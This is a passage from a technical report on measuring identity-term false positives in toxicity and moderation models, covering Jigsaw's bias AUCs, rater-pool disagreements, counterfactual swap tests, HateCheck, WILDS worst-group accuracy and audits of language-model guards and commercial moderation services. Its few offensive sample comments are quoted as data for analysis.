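That error is small, and it makes the model look worse than it is. If the search missed an unusual term that the model handles badly, the model would look better than it is. The toxic shares in the previous section, such as 28.38% for comments about gay people, could be further off. If the search turned up mostly heated arguments, the share among all comments about gay people would be lower than 28.38%.

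### Do raters from the group judge differently?

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared how three pools of raters judged 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. A third of the comments mentioned LGBTQ people, a third mentioned Black people, and a third mentioned neither. An outside company recruited the raters, who were all Americans aged 18 to 35. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. Five raters from each pool judged every comment, producing 382,500 annotations.

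On average, the pools' toxicity ratings hardly differed. The LGBTQ raters' odds of giving a more toxic rating were about 4% higher than the control pool's, and the African American raters' odds didn't differ significantly. So outsiders did not generally see toxicity where members of the group saw none. The odds of seeing a comment as an attack on someone's identity were 10% higher for the LGBTQ raters than for the control pool, and 6% higher for the African American raters.

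Individual comments showed larger differences, in both directions. On about 12% of comments, a group's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These are three of the most extreme cases:

| Comment | Control raters who called it toxic | Raters from the group who called it toxic | Perspective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 (LGBTQ) | 0.50 |
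| "Homosexuality, transgender sex-all are deviations from normal human behavior as well." | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (LGBTQ) | 0.74 |
| "In other words, he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist." | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 (African American) | 0.56 |

Whether Perspective scores the second comment correctly depends on which raters label it. The control pool labeled this comment about gay people harmless, which makes Perspective's score far too high and lowers BPSN AUC. But the LGBTQ pool labeled it toxic, so with their labels the same score is correct and raises Subgroup AUC.

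Chance could explain much of this disagreement, though. If a comment splits the public evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic", two pools of five people drawn from the same population would differ by at least a point 11% of the time. Among 5,000 such comments, about ten would get five toxic votes from one pool and none from the other. Goyal and colleagues took their examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences, where large chance differences are most likely to appear. The study had only one control pool; a second would have shown how much two groups of similar people disagree.

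Goyal and colleagues also found that 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of those on which the pools' averages were equal. They recommend having members of a group rate the comments that mention it. But they had chosen two-thirds of the sample because it mentioned LGBTQ or Black people, so 71% is only slightly above the rate in the whole sample. There is stronger evidence that comments with equal averages were less likely to mention an identity than the sample as a whole.

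They then trained a BERT model on each pool's labels and tested all three on template sentences. The control model had its lowest BPSN AUCs for "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "Muslim". The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels scored higher on all four, though only slightly for "gay". The model trained on African American raters' labels scored higher for "Muslim" but lower for "gay" and "queer", so using raters from one minority doesn't necessarily improve scores on terms for another.

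| Training labels from | AUC, template sentences | AUC, Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Control pool | 0.973 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ pool | 0.987 | 0.869 |
| African American pool | 0.972 | 0.914 |

The model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels ranked first on the templates and last on Civil Comments, whose labels come from ordinary crowd-workers. One possible reason is that it learned a standard those workers don't share, so its disagreements with them counted as mistakes. However, Goyal and colleagues trained only one model for each pool, so some of the differences between the models' results may also be due to chance.

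### What raters know and believe

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowd-workers to label tweets in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. Workers who were told the dialect were significantly less likely to call the tweets offensive.

This shows that the label depends on information that wasn't in the text, and Civil Comments raters had no such information about the commenters. The result doesn't prove that the more lenient labels are correct, since some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

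Labels also vary with raters' beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a later study by Sap and others, in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A pool with many such raters would label attacks on Black people as non-toxic, which would lower the BPSN AUC of a model that correctly scored them as toxic.

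Nobody outside Jigsaw can easily check for this, because the company has said little about who its raters are. Its chief operating officer commented in *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem* (Vanian, 2019) but did not say where the raters come from.

Marchiori Manerba and colleagues tried to find biased raters using only the released judgements. They treated each rater as a model, calculated the three bias AUCs against the final labels, and averaged them for each identity. They then sorted 8,034 raters into six clusters. One cluster, with 13% of the raters, agreed poorly with the final labels on every identity. Three small clusters each did much worse on a single identity (mental disability, women or Buddhists).

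Those three clusters may not reflect prejudice. The analysis included anyone who had rated at least ten comments, and few of ten comments would mention Buddhists. The method also treats the final label as the truth, so it can detect a rater who disagrees with the majority but not a mistake that most raters make, which is the kind that makes model A look perfect.

Bad labels can't explain Perspective's poor results on template sentences, because crowd workers didn't label those sentences. Smaller differences between groups on real comments are harder to interpret, because they could also come from differences in how well raters understood the comments.

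### The person mentioned, the author and the person addressed

Even with perfect labels, the metrics would measure only one of the ways identity can affect a toxicity score, because they ignore who wrote a comment and whom it addresses. Three invented comments show the difference:

| Comment | Identity mentioned | Author | Person addressed | Place in the metrics for "Muslim" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
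| "Most Muslims I know are tired of this debate." | Muslim | a Christian man | readers in general | subgroup |
| "The new bus timetable is useless." | none | a Muslim woman | the editor | background |
| "Go back where you came from." | none | a Christian man | a Muslim woman | background |

Testing whether the site flags Muslims more often than other people requires data on the commenters' own identities. Civil Comments can't provide this data because the release has no user IDs. It does link replies to earlier comments, so a researcher can see which comment someone was answering, but not who wrote it.

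Studies that do group text by author find a different problem. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and every classifier flagged African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than standard English. Vanian reported that Sap's team found the same problem in Perspective.

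Many of these tweets presumably say nothing about race. In Jigsaw's metrics, harmless comments like them would belong to the background for "black", where they couldn't affect BPSN AUC. Suppose 2% of harmless background comments are in African American English, and a model scores all of them above every toxic comment but makes no other mistakes. BPSN AUC for "black" is still 1.0, but BNSP AUC falls to 0.98, which a developer would read as a sign that the model misses a little abuse of Black people. The same drop would appear for every other identity with a similar background, so a developer couldn't tell from the values that the errors affect Black authors.

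Better labels might not solve the dialect problem. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a model can learn and amplify a link between dialect and abuse even from perfect annotations, just as a model can learn to associate "gay" with toxicity from correctly labelled comments.

The two kinds of bias can overlap. A gay man is probably more likely than a straight man to write "I'm gay", so a model that reacts to the word will tend to flag gay authors more often. How much more often depends on how many of their comments mention being gay. If 5% of gay authors' harmless comments and 1% of everyone else's mention it, and a site flags 20% of the harmless comments with a mention and 1% of the rest, then it flags 1.95% of gay authors' harmless comments and 1.19% of everyone else's. The rate is twenty times higher for comments that mention being gay, but less than twice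 as high for gay authors. To calculate the difference between authors, an operator would need information about commenters that many of them would rather not give.

### Groups with too few comments, or none

The identity questions have 24 options, but Jigsaw's contest scored only nine. Five of the rest are "other" options, and the remaining ten are named groups that have labels but didn't count towards the contest's bias AUCs: transgender, heterosexual and bisexual people, Hindus, Buddhists, atheists, Asian and Latino people, and people with physical or intellectual disabilities.

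Researchers can still calculate values for these groups, but with the wide confidence intervals that come with few comments.

Other groups have no option of their own. Native Americans fall under "other race or ethnicity" with every other unlisted ethnic group, and nonbinary people fall under "other gender". Immigrants and sex workers don't fit any of the five questions. "I am a black sex worker", one of the false positives from 2017, would count only as a comment about Black people. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that the list isn't comprehensive. They chose it partly so that each identity would have enough examples for meaningful results, so the data are least informative about the groups people rarely mention.

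## Which other tests catch what the AUC metrics miss?

The AUCs and the Average Equality Gaps (AEGs) depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't measure how many harmless comments an operator's threshold will flag, or how far the word "gay" moves the score of a particular sentence. Researchers use other tests to measure these, but a model can pass any one of them and still have identity-term false positives.

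### False positive rates at the site's own threshold

The most direct test is to count errors at the threshold a site uses. For each identity, the operator calculates the FPR gap, which is the FPR on comments that mention the identity minus the FPR on the background.

Suppose a site flags 12 of 400 harmless comments about Muslims and 40 of 4,000 other harmless comments. The FPRs are 3% and 1%, so the gap is 2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the gap is probably real, but its size is still uncertain.

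This test can detect harm caused by the flagging threshold even when the AUCs are perfect, and its result is easy to act on. For every 1,000 harmless comments about Muslims, this site flags about 20 more than it does for every 1,000 other harmless comments.

The FPR gap applies to one threshold and one version of the model, and it is 0 if the threshold is so high that the site flags nothing. Adding up the gaps for many terms, as Dixon and colleagues did, also hides their direction, because a term with an unusually low FPR raises the total as much as one with an unusually high FPR.

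Sites that review only the comments they flag can't calculate an FPR, because they don't know how many harmless comments they left unflagged. They can calculate the share of flagged comments that are harmless, but this share can be the same for two groups even when their FPRs differ. Suppose the site in the example also correctly flags 48 toxic comments about Muslims and 160 other toxic comments. Then 20% of the flagged comments in each group are harmless, although the FPR is three times as high for comments about Muslims. To find the FPR, the site has to label a random sample that includes comments it didn't flag.

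### Swapping the identity term

Another test changes "I am gay" to "I am straight" and records how much the score changes. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call the average change the counterfactual token fairness (CTF) gap. For a comment *x* and its swapped versions *x*′,

CTF gap(*x*) = average of |score(*x*) − score(*x*′)| over all swaps

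One study compared an ordinary toxicity model, trained on Wikipedia comments, with models designed to ignore identity terms. The "blind" model in the table receives the same placeholder in place of each of 35 listed identity terms. The "paired" model is penalized during training whenever swapping one identity term for another changes its output.

| Sentence | Ordinary model | Blind model | Paired model |
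|---|---|---|---|
| "Some people are gay" | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| "Some people are straight" | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| "Some people are Jewish" | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| "Some people are Muslim" | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| "Some people are Christian" | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

With the ordinary model, swapping "gay" for the other four terms changed the score by 0.96, 0.70, 0.52 and 0.94, an average of 0.78. Across short, non-toxic comments from an online forum, the average gap was 0.140 for the ordinary model and 0.002 for the paired model. Overall AUC did not reveal this difference, because it was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every model tested.

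The swap test measures the size of a shift, which an AEG can't do, and it holds the rest of the sentence constant. It can also find faults that error rates miss. Suppose "Christian" appears in the test data only in comments about church services, and "gay" only in comments about marriage law. A model could classify all of these correctly and still flag a harmless comment about gay people at a church service.

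However, a gap of zero doesn't rule out false positives. The blind model gives both "gay" and "straight" a score of 0.61, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag both sentences. Adding a word that doesn't name a social group, such as "tall", to the swaps would reveal this.

Developers can also train a model to pass the test. The paired model's gap on terms that Garg and colleagues had kept out of training was 0.076, only slightly smaller than the ordinary model's 0.091. A fair test therefore needs terms that the developers didn't use in training.

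Swapping one identity term for another can change more than the identity. "Christians go to church" becomes odd if only "Christians" changes to "Jews", and changing "black power" to "white power" turns a civil rights slogan into a racist one. Comments that mention several identities are even harder to test this way. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) proposes changing several terms together, because earlier work had concentrated on short texts or texts with a single identity term.

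A more basic objection is that some toxic sentences should score differently when the identity term is swapped. "That's so gay" uses the identity as an insult, while "That's so straight" usually doesn't. A model that has to score them equally must either miss the insult or flag the harmless sentence. In the test data, the paired model missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary model missed. The researchers judged that 27 of the 83, and none of the 20, were cases like "That's so gay".

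For this reason, Garg and colleagues focus on non-toxic comments of at most ten words. If a comment is harmless as written, most swapped versions should be harmless too. The objection is a good reason not to aim for a gap of zero on toxic comments, but it hardly applies to testing "I am gay", which is plainly harmless both before and after the swap.

### HateCheck and its functional tests

A functional test suite sorts test sentences by the skill they require and reports accuracy for each skill. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a suite for hate speech, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. It has 29 tests with 3,728 short cases, most of them from templates that cover seven groups. Five annotators checked each case. Eleven of the tests contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such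 as "I love immigrants" as the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

They tested two BERT models, each trained on a different collection of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. They tested Perspective in December 2020, using its identity attack score instead of its toxicity score, with a cut-off of 50%. The table shows the percentage of cases that each model classified correctly.

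| Type of case | BERT, first tweet set | BERT, second tweet set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements about a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive statements about a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
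| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

On HateCheck, Perspective wrongly flagged 16% of the neutral statements and 46% of the positive ones, such as "I love [group]." A comparison between groups would have missed this, because Perspective's accuracy on sentences that differed only in the group named was between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven groups. HateCheck also shows which kinds of sentences a model gets wrong, so a developer can look for more training examples of those kinds.

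SiftNinja's perfect results on neutral and positive statements mean little because it recognised only 9% of the hateful cases, and a model that flags almost nothing will pass any test made up only of harmless sentences.

Röttger and colleagues stress that passing a HateCheck test shows only the absence of a particular weakness. The suite has 18 neutral and 27 positive statements per group, and a model that gets all 45 right could still have an error rate as high as 8% on similar sentences. HateCheck also labels insults such as "You make me sick" as non-hateful because they don't target a protected group. A toxicity model should give these insults a high score, so anyone who runs HateCheck on one has to leave out or relabel such cases.

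The suite doesn't contain the same harmless sentences for every group, either. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) counts between 106 and 178 non-hateful cases per group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) shows how this can distort an FPR gap. One model tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on cases about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that exist for all seven groups, the FPR for Black people was 3.6 points above the average for the others, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Errors on reclaimed slurs still harm people, but they have a different cause from a false positive on "I am Black".

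*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to ten languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers languages of Southeast Asia.

### Worst-group accuracy in WILDS

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data. One consists of the 448,000 Civil Comments with identity labels. For each of eight identities, the benchmark divides the comments that mention it into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 overlapping groups. A model's worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any of these groups. Accuracy is 1 minus the FPR in a non-toxic group and 1 minus the false negative rate in a toxic group.

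In the original results, DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, classified 92.2% of all comments correctly but only 56.0% in its worst group.

Worst-group accuracy can be low even if all the AUCs are high, because accuracy depends on the threshold. For example, the calibrated model from the discussion of base rates has an AUC of 0.96 on comments of which 8% are toxic. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it classifies 99% of the harmless comments correctly but only 61% of the toxic ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 gets 89% of each right without changing any AUC.

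This explains much of DistilBERT's low result. When the WILDS team gave toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training, without using identity labels, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%. Group DRO, which focuses training on the group with the largest training error, reached 70.0%, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without identity labels.

A developer can achieve most of a good worst-group result by correcting the balance between toxic and non-toxic comments, so *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) goes too far when it interprets such a result as a sign that a model doesn't tend to treat identity as an indicator of toxicity. A poor result is also ambiguous unless the developer names the group. For one model in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the worst group was non-toxic comments that mention Black people, with 44.0% accuracy. The model wrongly flagged more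 than half of these comments, which is a serious false positive problem. If the worst group had been toxic comments about Christians, the same accuracy would have meant that the model missed more than half of the abuse in that group.

Progress on the benchmark has been modest. In a comparison from 2026, *UNMASK* reports these results:

| Training method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
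| Best method tested | 71.8% | 72.1% |

The best method for both models was DFR, which trains a model normally and then retrains only its last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. These figures are the best in one comparison but may not be the best ever reported. In 2021, *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* claimed a 4% gain over the best WILDS baseline. If that baseline was the 70.0% from Group DRO, the paper's method did better than anything in the 2026 table.

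Differences of a point or two could also be noise. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists only 533 toxic comments about Black people in the smaller of its two sets, so an accuracy of 70% on that group has a standard error of 2 points. Taking the lowest of 16 values biases the result downward. If a model's true accuracy were 75% in every group, and each estimate had an independent standard error of 2 points, the lowest would be about 71.5% on average.

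Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added a toxic and a non-toxic group for every pair of identities, bringing the total to 72, and every method's worst-group accuracy fell. Merging groups has the opposite effect. In their test of a newer Perspective model, Lees and colleagues describe taking the lowest accuracy across the eight identities, without separating toxic from non-toxic comments. If 20% of the comments about an identity are toxic, a model that gets 99% of the non-toxic ones and 50% of the toxic ones right has an accuracy of 89% for that identity, but its worst-group accuracy is at most 50%. Their figures therefore can't be compared with the usual WILDS results.

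### When templates are enough

Templates are enough to prove that a fault exists. They also suit rare identity terms such as "deaf", because a researcher can write as many test sentences as needed.

A site needs real comments to estimate how many harmless comments it will flag, and to check that a fix works outside the test sentences. Garg and colleagues added copies of comments with the identity terms swapped to the training data. The CTF gap on real non-toxic comments fell from 0.140 to 0.127, but on non-toxic template sentences it rose from 0.180 to 0.226. Someone who tested only on templates would have concluded that the method made the bias worse.

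### Choosing tests and reporting the results

The next table and the sample report after it are a synthesis of the evidence on these tests, not a published standard.

| Question | Test | Text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model rank harmless comments about a group above insults? | BPSN AUC | Labelled real comments, or templates for a first check |
| Does mentioning a group shift scores, even without errors in ranking? | AEG | The same |
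| How many more harmless comments about a group does this site flag? | FPR gap at the site's threshold | A random sample of the site's own comments |
| How much does one word change the score? | Substitution | Short harmless sentences, with some unfamiliar terms |
| Which kinds of sentence does the model misread? | HateCheck or a similar suite | Handwritten cases that fit the site's definition of toxicity |
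| Which group has the highest error rate at the threshold? | Worst-group accuracy, with the group named | Labelled real comments |
| Does the site flag gay commenters more often? | None of these | Data on who wrote the comments |

A minimal report should cover one version of one model and give the same information for every identity tested. Here is an invented example for comments about gay people, on a site with a threshold of 0.8:

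| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Comments about gay people | 800 non-toxic, 300 toxic |
| Background comments | 20,000 non-toxic, 1,800 toxic |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.90 (95% interval 0.88 to 0.92) |
| BPSN AUC | 0.93 (0.92 to 0.94) |
| BNSP AUC | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) |
| Negative AEG, positive AEG | 0.23, −0.08 |
| FPR at 0.8, comments about gay people | 7.0% (5.4% to 9.0%) |
| FPR at 0.8, background | 1.0% (0.9% to 1.1%) |
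| Substitution in 50 harmless sentences | Average score 0.31 with "gay", 0.12 with "straight", 0.11 with "tall"; 4 sentences cross the threshold only with "gay" |

The site flags harmless comments about gay people seven times as often as other harmless comments, despite a BPSN AUC of 0.93, which might look acceptable by itself. The substitution test suggests that the word itself is at least partly responsible.

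For a group with few comments, the report should give the counts even if the other values are too uncertain to use. If the site has only 60 harmless comments about deaf people and flags three, the FPR is 5%, with an interval from about 2% to 14%. If it has only nine toxic comments about them, it should leave out Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC and rely more on template sentences until it has more comments.

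## Do moderators built on language models make the same error, and can these metrics test them?

Sites replacing Perspective before Perspective closes will probably consider a language model. Some language models also flag harmless text that mentions an identity, but their false positive rates on one test of such text ranged from 1% to 94%. Most audits don't establish that the identity word causes the false positives. Jigsaw's metrics still work when the model gives a probability. When it gives only a verdict, they reduce to combinations of ordinary error rates, which are more useful on their own.

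### How a policy becomes a verdict

Perspective learned to score toxicity from labelled comments, and a site couldn't change the definition. With a language model, an operator can write a policy in ordinary words, such as a ban on content that demeans people for their religion, and send it with the text. The model returns a word such as "safe" or "unsafe".

A general language model such as Llama 3.1 can do this with a suitable prompt. A guard model is a language model with further training for this one task. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, describe four moderation systems that differ in what they return:

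| System | Developer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a category of harm |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Yes or no on whether a request is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Probability that the text breaks the policy in the prompt |
| Omni-Moderation | OpenAI | A score for each category of harm |

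WildGuard is designed mainly to check what people ask chatbots and what chatbots answer, so a site that runs it on reader comments is using it outside its main purpose.

Large models are also often too slow and expensive to check every post. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) says platforms typically reserve them for ambiguous posts that smaller, faster models can't handle. A site that does this also has to test the small model for identity-term false positives, because it determines which posts reach the language model.

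### Getting a score from the answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A developer can read off the probabilities of the two permitted answers and ignore the rest:

score = P("unsafe") / (P("unsafe") + P("safe"))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The developer can calculate every metric in this report from such scores. Hu (2026) obtained scores this way from both general and guard models in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of moderators.

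The scores tend to be extreme. Hu had to divide the general models' log-odds by between 2.7 and 9.0 to make their probabilities match how often the models were right. This division doesn't change any AUC, but rounding the probabilities can, by creating ties. Log-odds of 9 and 12 correspond to probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999994, which both become 1.00 when rounded to two decimals. It is safer to store the log-odds, ln P("unsafe") − ln P("safe").

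The answer can also depend on how the prompt labels the options. Hu asked models to choose (A) to flag a text or (B) to leave it alone, then swapped the letters. After the swap, Llama-3.1-8B went from flagging 97% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the XSTest test set to 33%. On a set of everyday moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B went from flagging 3% of the acceptable actions to 73%. A developer can ask with both labelings and average the log-odds of flagging, which cancels out a constant preference for one letter.

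Some services don't return the token probabilities. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini gave Hu only a verdict and a stated confidence from 1 to 10. A developer could convert a flag with a confidence of 9 into a score of 0.9, and a pass with the same confidence into 0.1, but many texts would then tie. A developer could also ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that flag the text as the score, but five repeats allow only six different scores. For all six general models in the study, token probabilities identified the verdicts most likely to be wrong better than either substitute did.

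Guard models that reason before they answer, such as *GuardReasoner* (2025), may be harder to test with AUC metrics. Once the model has written out an argument that a text is harmful, the probability it assigns to "unsafe" may be close to 1, even if the case was doubtful at the start.

### Six general models on harmless identity mentions

Hu took about 200 texts, half of them harmful, from each of seven safety benchmarks. One benchmark, ToxiGen, consists of statements about social groups, mostly written by a language model. People had rated these statements for toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu counted those rated 1 or 2 as benign and those rated 4 or 5 as harmful, and left out those rated 3.

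One of the benign statements begins "coming out to my parents was the hardest thing i ever had to do". Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but Gemma-2-9B did not. The next table gives each model's results on ToxiGen. The last column shows each model's average false positive rate on the other six benchmarks.

| Model | Benign ToxiGen statements flagged | Harmful ToxiGen statements missed | Benign texts flagged, other benchmarks |
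|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 0% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 2% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 28% | 16% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 72% | 11% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything in this setup, so its result on the coming-out sentence is little evidence of how it treats gay people. Mistral-7B is a better candidate for identity bias. It flagged 61% of 100 benign ToxiGen statements (95% interval about 51% to 70%), a much higher rate than elsewhere, except on Aegis. It flagged 65% of the benign texts in that general safety benchmark, so something other than identity words can also trigger a flag. A swap test would help. If Mistral-7B passed a sentence about telling one's parents about a move abroad but flagged the same sentence about coming out, the change of subject would have caused the flag.

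OLMo-2-7B has almost no false positives on ToxiGen because it flags very little. For example, it did not flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

The study also ran four guard models on six of the benchmarks, leaving out the moral judgments because they fall outside what guards are meant to detect:

| Model | Benign texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
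| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% |
| Average of the six general models | 33% | 18% |

All four guards flagged fewer benign texts than the average general model. But these averages cover very different kinds of text, so a guard could have a low average and still often flag benign identity mentions. Hu reports neither a ToxiGen figure for the guards nor a breakdown by group for any model. The study did release every verdict and score, so other researchers can calculate the guards' ToxiGen rates without rerunning the models.

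### Guards and filters on web text

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied identity directly by running sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, through three guards and four filters. Developers use such filters to remove unwanted text before training a language model. One filter is a blocklist of sexual words, and another is a small classifier trained on Jigsaw data.

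| System | Sentences with transgender mentions flagged | Sentences with cisgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% |
| Blocklist of sexual words | 76.8% | 48.5% |
| Classifier trained on Jigsaw data | 20.5% | 23.0% |

All three guards also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the systems over-flag marginalised groups.

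Their data can't support that conclusion without further checks, because these rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Among those, sentences about transgender people contained blocklisted sexual words far more often than sentences about cisgender people. Suppose a guard ignored identity and flagged 60% of the sentences with a blocklisted word and 7% of the others. It would flag 48% of the transgender sentences and 33% of the cisgender ones, matching MD-Judge's rates to the nearest percentage point. Qwen3Guard's gap could arise in the same way. Llama Guard 3's gap is somewhat too large for this explanation alone.

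The audit's most extreme result has the same problem. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But the blocklist flagged 99.3% of those sentences, so nearly all of them contained a sexual word, and many may come from the same kind of web page. Isolating the effect of identity would require comparing sentences with similar sexual content, or measuring false positive rates on sentences that people had judged harmless.

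Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guards flagged. This figure differs from a false positive rate because it is a share of the flagged text. The sample also included extra cases on which filters and guards disagreed. The students considered what a training corpus would lose if a text were removed, so they recommended keeping some escort advertisements that many comment sites would delete. Still, their judgments show that the guards remove a lot of text that a corpus builder might want.

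### Two audits of commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent over five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, both overall and for each group. From Civil Comments, they took only comments on which all the raters had agreed. These should be the easiest to classify, but the share of harmless comments flagged still varied enormously:

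| Service | Harmless Civil Comments flagged | Hateful or toxic Civil Comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Google's service, which runs on the language model PaLM 2, did even worse on ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. It flagged 385 of 400. Half of the statements were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

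The audit compared groups using pinned AUC, which can't distinguish false positives from missed abuse even on balanced data like these. Its swap test, which replaced terms for minorities with terms for the corresponding majority in template sentences and real posts, is more informative. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the scores of every service in both kinds of text. "Gay" raised them by 0.24 on average, but the broader term "LGBTQ+" raised them by only 0.05. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

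Hartmann and colleagues masked words in wrongly classified texts to see which ones had changed the score. For OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen, the five words with the strongest effect included "gay", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". They then sorted a sample of the false positives by cause. In that sample, the identity term alone had raised the score of a neutral statement in 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's.

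Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested three of the same services and a fourth, Clarifai, on comments from Jigsaw's competition. They reached almost the opposite conclusion, finding Google's service the fairest and OpenAI's the least fair. Every service except Google's had clear gaps, especially between comments about different sexual orientations.

The two audits disagree largely because they measured different things. Achara and Chhabra used demographic parity, which compares the share of comments flagged in each group and ignores whether the comments are toxic. A service that flags nearly everything scores well on this measure, and they found that Google's service flagged more comments as unsafe than the others did. A perfect moderator would score worse because, given the base rates in Civil Comments, it would flag comments about gay people 5.6 percentage points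 more often than comments about heterosexual people. The error rates and swap tests in *Lost in Moderation* are much better evidence about false positives on identity terms.

Many of the systems in these audits have successors. Achara and Chhabra tested OpenAI's text-moderation-007, which is older than Omni-Moderation. The guard audits above cover Llama Guard 3 but not Llama Guard 4, a larger model for text and images that *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) uses as a baseline. Hu tested gpt-5.4-mini, which flagged 10% of benign texts across the seven benchmarks, but did not report a separate figure for identity mentions. Wang and Song tested a newer general model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on HateCheck and reported results by group.

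### What happens to AUC when there is only a verdict

Many moderators return only "flag" or "don't flag". This affects AUC in the same way as the rounding in MLE-bench's grading script, because all texts with the same verdict tie. Let TPR be the share of toxic texts flagged and TNR the share of non-toxic texts left alone. Then

AUC = TPR × TNR + ½ × [TPR × (1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR) × TNR]
 = (TPR + TNR) / 2

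For BPSN AUC, the TPR comes from the background and the TNR from the subgroup. Two very different moderators can therefore have the same value:

| Toxic background texts flagged | Neutral subgroup texts flagged | BPSN AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85 |
| 70% | 0% | (0.70 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.85 |

The first moderator flags one in five neutral texts about the group. The second flags none of them, and its BPSN AUC is below 1 only because it misses abuse of other people. A developer who read the second moderator's 0.85 as a sign of false positives would try to fix a fault it doesn't have.

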